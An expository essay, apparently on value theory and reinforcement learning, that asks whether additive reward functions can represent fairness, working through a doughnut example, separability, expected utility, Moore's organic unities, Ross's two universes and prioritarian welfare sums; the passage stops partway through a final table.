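# Can additive reward functions represent fairness and other goals that do not divide into parts?

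## What it means for a value or a reward to be additive

An additive value function scores a whole by scoring each of its parts separately and adding the results. Economists use such functions to describe how a shopper compares baskets of goods. Some moral philosophers use them to compare states of the world, and computer scientists use them as reward functions, which specify what a learning program should aim for. Addition is convenient because one can judge each part without looking at the rest. Fairness and justice seem to depend on how the parts relate to one another, so there is reason to doubt that a sum can capture them.

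A simple example raises doubt about whether additive rewards can represent fairness. An adult hands out two doughnuts, one after the other, to two children, A and B. There are four possible results, AB, BA, AA and BB, where the first letter is the child who gets the first doughnut and the second letter is the child who gets the second. Only AB and BA are fair. An additive reward scores each result by a sum, r₁(first) + r₂(second), where r₁ depends only on who gets the first doughnut and r₂ only on who gets the second.

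- AB beats AA only if r₁(A) + r₂(B) > r₁(A) + r₂(A), which means r₂(B) > r₂(A).
- BA beats BB only if r₁(B) + r₂(A) > r₁(B) + r₂(B), which means r₂(A) > r₂(B).

These requirements contradict each other, so no choice of numbers ranks the fair results above the unfair ones.

The totals for AB and BA together contain r₁(A), r₁(B), r₂(A) and r₂(B) once each, and so do the totals for AA and BB. The fair pair and the unfair pair therefore have the same average total whatever the rewards are, so any rewards that put AB and BA in joint first place also put AA and BB there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a small learning problem with two situations and two actions, where any reward that makes both ways of alternating the actions optimal also makes it optimal to repeat one action.

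The doughnut example comes from *Remembering to Be Fair*, in which Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) imagine 24 doughnuts and three children, and test for fairness by checking at the end whether every child got the same number. Weirich (2015) gives an example similar to the two-doughnut case in *Separability*, a philosophical study of how people can simplify decisions. Someone picks two gloves, each either left or right, and wants a pair. A right glove is the better first choice if the second is left, and a left glove is better if the second is right.

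### Additive and separable

A textbook chapter on decision theory, also titled *Separability*, illustrates the definition with a flat for rent. The tenant cares about size, location and price. A size of 40 square metres scores 1, a central location scores 2 and a rent of £500 scores −1, so the flat scores 2. The tenant's values are additive relative to these attributes if every flat's score is the sum of its attribute scores. Attributes that differ in importance don't need separate weights, because a weight on price, for example, can be included in the scores for price.

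Additivity makes a person's values much simpler to record. Someone who cares about ten independent yes-or-no matters faces 1,024 possible combinations of them. A full record of that person's values may need a number for each combination, but if the values are additive, twenty numbers are enough, two for each matter.

A ranking is separable if the better version of one part stays the same whatever the other parts are. Every additive ranking is separable because, as in the doughnut proof, the parts that two options share add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect which total is higher. The ranking of doughnut results by fairness is not separable, because who should get the second doughnut depends on who got the first.

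Separability in this sense covers only one part at a time, which is not enough to guarantee a sum. Suppose that a tenant prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach when both flats cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. The tenant may still prefer larger flats to smaller ones and cheaper flats to more expensive ones, other things equal. But no sum can represent these preferences, because equal prices would add the same amount to both flats' totals and so could not change their order. Strong separability also rules out this case, by requiring that the tenant's ranking of any two flats not depend on the attributes they share. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strongly separable preferences have an additive representation if they are complete and transitive, at least three attributes matter, and a technical assumption of continuity holds. With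 only two attributes, a different condition is needed. The doughnut proof does not need Debreu's theorem, because it relies only on the easier result that additive preferences are separable.

### Why "more than the sum" proves little

People who doubt that values add up often point to wholes that seem worth more than their parts. The philosopher G. E. Moore called a whole an organic unity if its intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. But such a difference is only weak evidence that no sum can rank the wholes correctly.

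Suppose the value of a situation is the product of two people's welfare levels, so that levels of 4 and 5 give 20 rather than their sum, 9. The logarithm of a product of positive numbers is the sum of their logarithms, and taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers. Ranking situations by the product therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. A set of online notes on the economic theory, *notes on separability* (2023), makes the general point that any increasing transformation of a score represents the same choices, though the transformed score will usually no longer be a sum. Weirich gives a milder case, in which an extra apple adds less value to a basket the more bananas it already holds. More apples are still always better than fewer, so apples remain separable from bananas.

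A reversal, where the better choice for one part switches when another part changes, is much stronger evidence. It is a feature of the ranking, which no rescaling of the scores can change, so the doughnut case rules out every possible sum.

One way around this is to divide the whole differently. *Separability* suggests that if preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list has probably left out something the person cares about. Here the missing item would be whether the children got the same number of doughnuts. If that item scores 1 for yes and 0 for no, and everything else scores 0, the totals are correct. Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that additivity matters only for certain ways of dividing things up, roughly those in which the parts, like the wholes, could exist independently. Equality between two children could not exist without the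 children and their doughnuts, so it seems a poor candidate for such a part.

The new item makes the total correct, but someone must first compare the doughnuts with each other, which the sum was supposed to make unnecessary. So it seems best to call an objective non-decomposable only relative to parts fixed in advance, meaning that its score for a whole is not a sum of scores for those parts.

### Chance and expected utility

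So far every result has been certain. Choices with uncertain results involve another sum, called expected utility. An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in all the detail that matters to the person choosing. A utility is a number attached to an outcome. To find the expected utility of a gamble, multiply each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and add the results. A sure utility of 10 and an even chance of −10 or 30 both have an expected utility of 10, so someone who ranks gambles by expected utility is indifferent between them.

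John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over gambles fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). If they prefer one gamble to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third (transitivity). If a gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it (continuity). Most of the disputes are about the fourth axiom, independence, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an example. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same bias. The first coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Under independence, the person must prefer the first coin, whatever the bias. The chocolate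 is common to both coins and doesn't affect the comparison, so the axiom amounts to separability across the possible outcomes of chance.

Utilities that fit a person's preferences are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, infer that a utility of 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

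Independence applies to chances and does not restrict how the parts of a single outcome combine. If AB and BA have a utility of 1 and AA and BB have a utility of 0, ranking gambles over the four results by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The preference for fairness is then additive over chances but not over doughnuts.

### Reward over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's history is the sequence of what it has observed and done so far, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a history. The designer often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The agent's task is to find a policy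 with a high expected return.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton defends this set-up with his reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected value of the total of a single numerical signal. The total is a sum of the signal over steps, and the expected value is a sum of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax three implicit assumptions, including this hypothesis.

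The strength of the hypothesis depends on what the reward may take into account. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In the doughnut case, the agent would get 0 for giving away the first doughnut and 1 for giving the second to the other child. But calculating these rewards requires remembering which child got the first doughnut, and over a long history this may take more memory than any real agent has. Most work therefore uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, and needs a further condition on preferences over time.

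If the description of the present step leaves out who got the first doughnut, a Markov reward reduces to r₁ and r₂, which leads to the same contradiction. Discounting doesn't change this, because it replaces r₂ with γr₂ on both sides of each inequality, and the positive factor γ cancels.

### Three senses of "represent"

Whether a sum can represent fairness also depends on how much agreement the word demands. The weakest demand is that the sum and the goal pick the same best option. A sum can meet it here. Pay 1 if A gets the first doughnut, 1 if B gets the second, and nothing otherwise:

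| Result | Fair? | First doughnut | Second doughnut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AA | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BB | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BA | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises this total will produce AB, which is fair. But BA, which is just as fair, has the lowest total. If the first doughnut goes to B by accident, the agent gets a higher total by giving B the second one as well.

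Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reject the weak sense for a similar reason. They note that any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is optimal under some Markov reward, so the question of what rewards can express becomes rather trivial. They add that in complex environments a learning program usually does not find the best policy and ends up choosing among imperfect ones, where the reward helps only if it ranks them correctly.

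In a stricter sense, an additive reward function represents a goal if it gives the same ranking of all sure outcomes as the goal does. No sum over the two doughnuts represents fairness in this sense, but the sum of the logarithms of welfare levels represents their product.

Two functions that rank sure outcomes the same way can still rank gambles differently. Suppose the choice is between a certain outcome in which two people have welfare 4 and 5 and a coin flip that leaves both at 1 or both at 10. The product is 20 for the sure outcome, and the coin's expected product is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, so someone who maximises the expected product takes the coin. The expected sum of logarithms is log 20 for the sure outcome and log 10 for the coin, so someone who maximises the expected sum refuses the coin. The strongest sense of "represent" therefore requires the same ranking of gambles. For an agent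 acting under uncertainty, this includes the ranking of policies, since each policy produces a gamble over histories.

The doughnut sum also fails to capture fairness when the choice is between gambles. A coin flip between AB and BA always gives each child one doughnut, while a flip between AA and BB always leaves one child with none. Both flips give each child an even chance at each doughnut, so every sum r₁ + r₂ has the same expected total for both.

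### What the sum runs over

A sum over children can represent the preference for AB and BA, even though no sum over steps can. Suppose a child counts 0 with no doughnuts, 1 with one, and 1.5 with two. AB and BA then total 2, while AA and BB total 1.5, so the ranking is correct.

So the question has to be asked separately for each thing that people add up. Moore and W. D. Ross disputed whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Economists add over people, and equality is the hard case. Decision theorists add over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, but a lottery can seem fairer than any sure result. Reinforcement learning adds rewards over steps in time, and when several people have a stake, it matters whether fairness concerns what each can expect or what each actually gets. Developers of language models add up scores on separate criteria to grade a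 single answer, and they average the judgements of many raters and users to decide what a model should learn.

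## Adding up the parts of a whole, and Moore's and Ross's objection

Moral philosophers have argued about sums of value mainly since 1903, when G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica*. Heathwood (2013) writes in *Organic Unities* that earlier writers on ethics, apart from Franz Brentano, had mostly missed the subject. Moore was concerned with intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself rather than as a means to something else. A visit to the dentist, for example, is usually good only as a means. Moore thought that a great many different things are good in themselves, so he needed to know how their values combine.

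### Moore's principle

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore claims that there is "no regular proportion" between how much a whole is worth and the sum one gets by adding up its parts' values. Two good things, or a good thing and an indifferent one, may form a whole worth far more than that sum, and two bad things may form a whole much worse than their combined badness. Moore calls all of this certain. He is less sure that adding something bad can improve a whole, but he thinks it possible, and his view of punishment depends on it.

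Moore illustrates the principle with the enjoyment of beauty. A beautiful object that nobody is conscious of has little value, and perhaps none, while being conscious of it has great value. Consciousness can't supply the difference by itself, because it would then have to add the same large amount wherever it occurs. Suppose an unseen sunset is worth 1 and someone's seeing it is worth 100. If values added up, consciousness would be worth 99. Looking at a blank wall would then also be worth 99, even if the wall itself is worth 0. But looking at a blank wall is worth very little, so the values don't add up.

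However, these numbers do not rule out every sum. If looking at the wall is worth 2, the order from best to worst is seen sunset, seen wall, unseen sunset, unseen wall. Scores of 2 for consciousness and 1 for beauty give totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the same order. Moore's case therefore refutes a claim about amounts of value but leaves open whether some other sum could rank the wholes correctly. His case would be stronger if being conscious of a neutral object were sometimes worse than not noticing it, because consciousness would then improve one whole and worsen another. Moore does say that some states of consciousness may be positively bad, but he doesn't rest the argument on them.

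The argument also depends on consciousness having the same value in front of the wall as in front of the sunset. Moore insists that a part of a valuable whole has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. He compares denying this to inferring that each of two stones is two because together they number two. A living arm might have no value apart from a body, even if it adds much to the body's value. People then say that the arm has value "as a part", which Moore thinks is just a way of saying that it has none.

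A part with no value of its own can still be indispensable to a good whole. Moore explains this by contrasting parts with means. If the laws of nature were different, the same good thing might exist without the means that now produces it and be just as good. But if someone takes away a part, what remains is no longer the thing that was good. So something's existence can be far more desirable in one setting than in another, although its own value is the same in both.

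Moore held the value of parts fixed because he believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* traces his doctrine of organic unities to this belief. As Heathwood explains, pleasure in another person's suffering could be exactly like pleasure in another person's happiness, considered purely as pleasure, so Moore had to count both as good. But if the suffering is worth −10 and the pleasure +5, adding them gives −5, and the sadist's enjoyment makes the situation better than the suffering alone. To avoid this result while still counting the pleasure as good, Moore had to say that the combination has a badness of its own.

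He treated deserved punishment in a similar way, with the opposite sign. A crime is bad and the criminal's suffering is also bad, but Moore thought that the two together could be less bad than the crime without the suffering. He separated the value a thing has "as a whole" from its value "on the whole". The formula, which Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, sets out, is:

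value on the whole = value as a whole + the values of the parts

Suppose the crime is worth −10, the suffering −5 and the punished crime −8. The parts add up to −15, so the combination must have a value of +7 as a whole. In Moore's view, suffering makes an innocent person's situation worse but a criminal's situation better. Because the effect of suffering reverses, anyone who shares his judgement about punishment has to give up every sum over wrongdoing and suffering, however they rescale the scores. Many people instead regard a criminal's suffering as justified only when it prevents further harm, and they can keep the sum.

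### Ross's two universes

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave a related argument that doesn't depend on approving of punishment. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) includes among the basic duties a duty of justice, which requires people to upset or prevent any distribution of happiness that does not match merit. He later argues that a distribution that does match merit is also good in itself. He asks the reader to imagine two universes with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable. In the other, the reverse is true. Ross expects nearly everyone to judge the first universe much better. Since the totals are equal, he concludes that matching happiness to virtue is a further good.

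Ross's comparison of whole universes rules out the reply that rewarding virtue is good only because it encourages more virtue. His totals would already include any virtue encouraged this way, and a universe has nothing outside it to affect. Heathwood describes a parallel dispute about whether a life that gets steadily better is preferable to one that gets steadily worse, when the days in each have the same total value. Critics in that dispute say that an upward path is valuable only for its effects.

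To see what Ross's comparison does to a sum, it helps to score one person at a time. Brown gives the following numbers for a ranking that the philosopher Graham Oddie attributes to Kant:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness raises the value of a virtuous person's situation from 4 to 6 and lowers the value of a vicious person's situation from 2 to 0. As in the doughnut example, adding one score for character and another for happiness cannot produce these values, because happiness would have to score higher than unhappiness for the virtuous person and lower for the vicious person.

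In the smallest version of Ross's universes, each contains one virtuous person and one vicious person. In the just universe, the virtuous person is happy and the vicious person is unhappy. In the unjust universe, the reverse is true. Each universe contains one virtuous character, one vicious character, one happy life and one unhappy life, so any sum over those four items gives both the same total. A sum over persons gives 6 + 2 = 8 for the just universe and 4 + 0 = 4 for the unjust one. Adding works here as long as each person's virtue and happiness are scored together.

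Ross's comparison requires only that happiness add more value to a virtuous life than to a vicious one, so it would succeed even without a reversal. If the vicious person scored 3 when happy and 2 when unhappy, happiness would be good for everyone, but the just universe would still score 6 + 2 = 8 and the unjust one 4 + 3 = 7. A sum over virtue and happiness could rank single persons correctly here, with 2 points for virtue and 1 for happiness, but it would still score the two universes equally.

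A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only intrinsic good, will say that the two universes are equally good and that the contrary judgement is a prejudice in favour of rewarding virtue. Ross has no further argument against this, since his method is to ask what thoughtful people believe on reflection. His own beliefs about justice were less settled than the example suggests. In his chapter on duty he names "three main things" as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge and, with some limits, pleasure. He leaves out justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) records that he called justice a duty and not a value in early writings and wavered in *The Right and the Good*. In his later *Foundations of Ethics* he was fairly clear that justice is good, in the sense that it is right to take satisfaction in it. He ranked it below virtue, which he thought infinitely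 better than pleasure.

### Whether a part can change its value

Someone can accept all these judgements about wholes and still reject Moore's account of them. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that even the intrinsic value of a part can vary with its context. On this account, a sadist's pleasure may simply be bad, with no good in it to outweigh.

Brown had compared the two positions in an earlier paper, *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, from 2007. He defines two conditions, which come to roughly this:

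- Additivism: the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts have in that whole.
- Invariabilism: a part has the same value in every whole it belongs to.

Together, additivism and invariabilism imply atomism, the thesis that every whole is worth the sum of fixed values attached to its parts. Under additivism, the value of a virtuous and happy life is the value virtue has in it plus the value happiness has in it. Under invariabilism, virtue and happiness have those same values everywhere else. If atomism is absurd, as Brown holds, one of the two conditions must be false. Moore rejects additivism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism.

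Moore and Dancy can both reproduce the table above if virtue is worth 4, vice 2 and unhappiness 0. Moore could say that happiness is always worth 2. A virtuous and happy life comes to 4 + 2 = 6, which matches the table. A vicious and happy life comes to 2 + 2 = 4, so Moore adds −4 for that combination as a whole, which brings it to 0. Dancy could say that happiness is worth 2 in a virtuous life and −2 in a vicious one, which gives 6 and 0 directly.

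Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, shows that the "holistic" reading, which was Moore's, and the "conditionality" reading, in which parts change their value on entering a whole, can always agree about overall value. To turn a conditional account into a holistic one, we add up the changes in the parts' values and count the sum as the value of the whole as a whole. To go the other way, we credit Moore's extra value to any one of the parts. Both conversions leave the overall value unchanged.

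Hurka adds that one reading may express a view better than the other. For deserved punishment, Moore's version seems better because it lets us say that the criminal's pain is still bad and something to regret. For the sadist, it seems more natural to say that the pleasure itself is bad. On the conditional reading, we must also decide which part changes in value. It would be odd to say that punishment makes the crime itself less bad, and less odd to say that guilt makes the suffering less bad, but the totals are the same either way.

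Part of the disagreement is about the word "intrinsic". *Value Theory* (2014) distinguishes two views. The strict view, which Moore held, is that a state's intrinsic goodness depends only on its non-relational properties. The looser view counts whatever portion of the world's goodness is located in the state, and so allows happiness to be good only in virtuous people.

Dancy argues for changing values by appealing to a link between values and reasons, which might cause trouble for Moore. Moore grants that it is far more desirable for a thing to exist in some settings than in others, so people have more reason to want it there, yet he denies that it has any more value there. Brown uses the same link to defend Moore's side, and also objects that Dancy's view requires needlessly many values, since happiness would need a separate one for every setting. Hurka's result means that the dispute makes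 no difference to how anyone should rank wholes. If no sum of fixed scores for virtue and happiness can produce a given ranking, that holds whichever side is right.

### Whether the parts have any value of their own

Moore and Dancy agree that the parts have values, and disagree only about whether those values change. Zimmerman doubts that the parts in the standard examples have values at all. Suppose John takes pleasure in Mary's pain, and this is bad, with a value of −10. We might naturally count John's being pleased as good, at +5, and the whole would then need a value of −15 as a whole to bring the total to −10. Zimmerman thinks the +5 is a mistake, because "John is pleased" leaves open whether the pleasure is innocent or malicious. He holds that without that information the state is neither good, bad nor neutral, and calls it "evaluatively inadequate".

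Zimmerman supports this by asking what attitudes would be fitting. If something is good, it is fitting to welcome it for its own sake. But when John enjoys Mary's pain, there is nothing to welcome, not even a small good outweighed by a larger evil. Zimmerman answers the objection that pleasure on its own is surely good by distinguishing being pleased from being *just* pleased, which means having a kind of pleasure to which questions of fittingness and desert do not apply. Being just pleased may well be good. But John's malicious pleasure is inappropriate, so it doesn't contain a state of being just pleased, and the goodness of that state is no evidence about the parts of John's pleasure.

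The proposal needs one more rule to avoid counting the same evil more than once. If John is also sitting down and smoking a cigar, then his being pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking is presumably worth −10 as well. Its parts include his being pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and his being pleased at Mary's pain, each worth −10, so adding them would give −20. Zimmerman therefore adds only basic values, which belong to states that have value but contain no smaller state that has value. John's being pleased at Mary's pain is basic, so the sitting and smoking don't change the total.

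The philosopher Noah Lemos objects that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, and that this comparison requires both states to have value. Zimmerman answers that we prefer John's being pleased for the sake of the fuller state that makes it true, such as his being pleased with a certain intensity for a certain time. This answer seems fair and fits Ross's table well. "This person is happy" would have no value by itself, while "this person is virtuous and happy" would be worth 6. The four cells of the table would then be the states with basic value, and it would be natural to add up their values across persons.

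Zimmerman has more difficulty with compassion. Jane is pained by Mary's pain, and many philosophers think that this is good. Zimmerman doubts it but accepts it for the sake of argument. Jane's pain has a definite length and intensity, and it seems bad even though it is part of something good. In an earlier book Zimmerman treated such pain as evaluatively inadequate, but he now considers that a mistake and grants that the pain may be bad. He groups deserved punishment with these cases. To preserve the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, he suggests that Jane's compassion has another part, her experiencing an appropriate emotion, whose goodness makes up for the pain. He admits that he has no argument that the values balance, but says he knows no good reason to deny it.

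That is a weak defence, because one can always suppose an extra part with whatever value the total requires. Zimmerman ends by doubting that the dispute matters much, since both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes. For compassion and punishment, his reply amounts to adding more parts.

### Lengthening the list of parts

Ross considered counting the relation between a whole's elements as a further element, and rejected the idea. In a passage that Zimmerman quotes, he grants that a whole may owe some of its value to the relations between its elements, but says that their co-presence "cannot fairly be called another element". Zimmerman agrees that a relation cannot be part of a physical object, but thinks that a particular instance of a relation might be part of a state of affairs. Ross himself does something similar when he adds justice to virtue and pleasure on his list of goods,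 since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, virtue and pleasure are states of mind and justice is a relation between them. He could reply that a new good need not be a new part, but the arithmetic is the same either way, because the list now has an entry for the value that virtue and pleasure leave out.

How far the repair can go is a matter of algebra. Let g be 1 if a person is virtuous and 0 if vicious, and let h be 1 if the person is happy and 0 if unhappy. Any table of values for the four cases has the form

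V(g, h) = a + b·g + c·h + d·g·h

and the four numbers come straight from the table:

- The vicious and unhappy person has g = 0 and h = 0, so a = 2.
- The virtuous and unhappy person is worth 4, so a + b = 4 and b = 2.
- The vicious and happy person is worth 0, so a + c = 0 and c = −2.
- The virtuous and happy person is worth 6, so a + b + c + d = 6 and d = 4.

The result is V = 2 + 2g − 2h + 4gh. The last term is an interaction term, which counts only when the person is both virtuous and happy. Its coefficient, d, measures how much more value happiness adds to a virtuous life than to a vicious one, here 2 − (−2) = 4. A sum over virtue and happiness alone fits the numbers if and only if d is 0. Ross's judgement about the two universes is equivalent to the claim that d is positive.

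The same method works for any number of yes-or-no features. Each set of features, including the empty set, has one term, which counts only when all the features in the set are present. We can find the coefficients by starting with the case in which no feature is present, then taking the cases with one feature, then those with two, and so on. In each case, the only unknown is the coefficient for the full set of features present, so we can always solve for it. With n features, there are at most 2ⁿ terms. If knowledge joins virtue and happiness as a third feature, there are up to eight terms: a constant, three for single features, three for pairs and one for all three.

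Any function of yes-or-no features can be written as a sum if the list of terms is long enough, so the claim that some list of terms adds up correctly cannot be wrong. Ten features may need 1,024 terms, which is as many as there are possible cases. A rule that allowed interactions between two features but not among three or more would need only 56 terms: one constant, ten for single features and 45 for pairs. That rule would be a real restriction, because a case in which three features matter jointly would refute it.

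Oddie suggested a shorter repair, which Brown discusses. Instead of adding an interaction term, replace happiness with "just deserts", a feature that a person has if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. Give 4 points for virtue and 2 for just deserts:

| Person | Virtue | Just deserts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
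| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals match the earlier table, and happiness has no score of its own. Oddie counts a value function as additive if at least one list of independent features produces the right totals in this way. Every combination of these features must be possible, and each complete situation must correspond to exactly one combination.

His version of additivity does exclude some views, such as the view that a virtuous and happy life is good and the other three cases are equally worthless. There are only three ways to describe the four cases with two independent yes-or-no features: virtue and happiness, virtue and just deserts, or happiness and just deserts. Whichever pair one chooses, two of the worthless cases differ only in one feature, so the two versions of that feature must score the same. The same reasoning applies to the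 other feature. The best case must then score the same as the rest, which contradicts the assumption that it is better. An interaction term can represent this view, since V = gh gives 1 for the best case and 0 for the others.

Brown objects that Oddie's restriction is arbitrary. If there are exactly five complete situations, no list of independent features can describe them, because the number of combinations would be a product of whole numbers larger than 1, and five is prime. No value function could then be additive in Oddie's sense.

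### Parts that can exist on their own

In his own 2020 proposal, Brown drops the requirement that features be independent. He treats the things that have value as propositions, and counts one proposition as part of another if the second entails the first. "This person is virtuous" and the vaguer "this person is virtuous or happy" are therefore both parts of "this person is virtuous and happy".

Parts of this kind often overlap, and a naive sum counts the overlap twice. The overlap is complete when a proposition is joined to itself. "Snow is white and snow is white" means the same as "snow is white", but a naive sum makes it worth twice as much, so the value must be zero. The same reasoning applies to every proposition, so on the naive definition nothing has any value. Brown concludes that a sum should include only parts that do not overlap. The smallest such parts are propositions that each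 exclude a single complete situation.

For Ross's table there are four smallest parts. One of them is "this person is not both virtuous and happy", and the others exclude the other three cases in the same way. To be virtuous and happy is to be in none of the other three situations, so that whole consists of the three parts that exclude them. Call the sum of all four parts' values T. Each whole is then worth T minus the value of the part that excludes it. Adding up the four wholes gives 4T − T = 3T, and the values in the table add up to 12, so T is 4. Each part is therefore worth 4 minus the value of the situation it excludes:

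| Smallest part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not vicious and happy | 4 |

The virtuous and happy life contains all of these parts except the one in the top row, so its value is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The vicious and happy life contains all except the one in the bottom row, so its value is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. Adding these parts gives the ranking that no sum over virtue and happiness could produce. Brown proves that the method works for any assignment of values to complete situations, so additivity in this sense is compatible with any view about their value.

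Brown discusses only whether the values of the parts can add up to the value of the whole. He anticipates the complaint that working out the parts' values from the totals looks like cheating. He replies that it is a further claim to say the parts' values explain the value of the whole, and an implausible one, since the smallest parts contain the least information.

The table also shows why he thinks such parts do not matter in practice. Anyone who is not both virtuous and happy must be in one of the other three situations, and people care about which one. Brown's example is the proposition that either you win the lottery or you are killed. Whether you should want it to be true depends on which half would be true. He distinguishes this from a painting that is good because its two halves contrast. The owner could cut the painting in two and hang each half by itself, without the contrast, so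 the values of the parts matter, and they may well not add up to the value of the whole.

By this test, additivity over persons is a claim that could be false, while additivity over their features, such as virtue and happiness, seems to be only an accounting convention. A universe could contain the virtuous person without the vicious one, but a person can't be happy without having some character, so happiness never occurs by itself. Moore's beauty example gives a mixed result. The sunset can exist unseen, but it is hard to imagine consciousness that isn't consciousness of anything.

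The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees with Brown about the values of propositions. His paper *On Brown on the composition of value* describes two non-arbitrary ways to assign values to parts of a complete situation. One comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which values a vague proposition by averaging the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If winning the lottery is worth 10, being killed is worth −100, and death is 99% likely given that one of them happens, then "you win or you are killed" is worth 0.1 − 99 = −98.9. These values don't add up in Brown's way. If all complete situations were equally good, every proposition should be equally good too, but Brown's sum would give different values to propositions with different numbers of parts.

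Schwarz's other structure is closer to Ross. When people compare outcomes, they weigh pros and cons that are reasons in their own right. Someone whose only basic aims are to be rich and to be famous has a reason to want each. Being "rich or famous" is not a third aim and has no intrinsic value. Schwarz would like to say that the values of such basic aims add up to the value of a world, though not in Brown's sense. Brown would probably ask why one should prefer that list of aims to another that gives the same totals. Schwarz says he isn't sure how to answer, but he denies that judgements about entire worlds are the only evidence.

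Schwarz seems right about the evidence. People who favour justice can usually say so, and can recognise it in a new case before deciding how good the case is overall. But nobody has a view about the value of not being both vicious and unhappy until someone calculates it.

### Whether "justice" saves the sum or empties it

This gives a reason to take justice more seriously than an arbitrary correction term. Ross defines it in advance as happiness in proportion to merit, and one can check whether a person has it without knowing what the total should be. But a good definition is not enough to make the sum informative. For a single person, Ross's list of virtue, happiness and justice provides three scores, and a starting value makes four numbers. The table has four cells, so these numbers can reproduce any table, including one in which it is best for vicious people to be happy and virtuous people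 to be miserable, which would only require a negative score for justice. At this level, additivity with the extra term rules nothing out, and Ross disagrees with the hedonist only about the size of one score.

The same list is very restrictive when there are many people. Ten people with two yes-or-no features each have twenty features between them, and a function of twenty such features may need 1,048,576 terms. Applying Ross's three scores and a starting value to each person in the same way, then adding up the results, uses only a tiny fraction of these terms. The total can include an interaction between a person's virtue and that person's happiness, but no interaction between different people. Someone who disagrees can therefore look for a case in which the value of the whole depends on an interaction between different people.

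Adding up a separate score for each person can fail if desert is comparative. Suppose two people are equally virtuous, and each receives either half or all of the happiness they deserve. Someone who cares above all that equally good people fare equally well will want the second person to receive half if the first receives half, and all if the first receives all. The better result for the second person then depends on what the first receives, so no separate scores for the two people can produce that ranking when added, even if each score takes full account of how much happiness the person deserves.

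## Adding up people's welfare when equality matters

Welfare economists usually set aside what people deserve. They assume that how well each person's life goes can be measured by a number that is comparable between people, and they rank outcomes by these numbers alone. In the outcome (4, 25), one person has a welfare of 4 and another has 25. Suppose also that every outcome is certain. Many ways of ranking outcomes by a sum over people favour equality, but it is disputed whether they do so in the right way.

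### Sums that favour equality

Utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare, so they are indifferent between (10, 10) and (1, 19). To favour equality, one can put each person's welfare u through a function f before adding:

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

The function has to be increasing, so that a gain to anyone is an improvement, and strictly concave, so that each extra unit of a person's welfare adds less to the sum than the one before. Any such sum satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the outcome, provided the transfer does not reverse their positions.

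Derek Parfit named this approach "the priority view" in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Philosophers now call it prioritarianism, and Adler and Holtug's *Prioritarianism* (2019) defines it by a sum of this kind. Economists had the idea earlier. *Lessons from economics*, by the philosopher John Broome, cites a 1980 textbook that states it. Broome thinks it could fairly be called economists' standard account of the value of equality.

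Nash welfare, the product of people's welfare levels, gives the same order as the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm is increasing and strictly concave, so for positive levels Nash welfare has the prioritarian form too. The choice of f makes a large difference, as three possible outcomes for two people show:

| Outcome | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 30) | 31 | 6.48 | 3.40 |
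| (4, 25) | 29 | 7.00 | 4.61 |
| (11, 11) | 22 | 6.63 | 4.80 |

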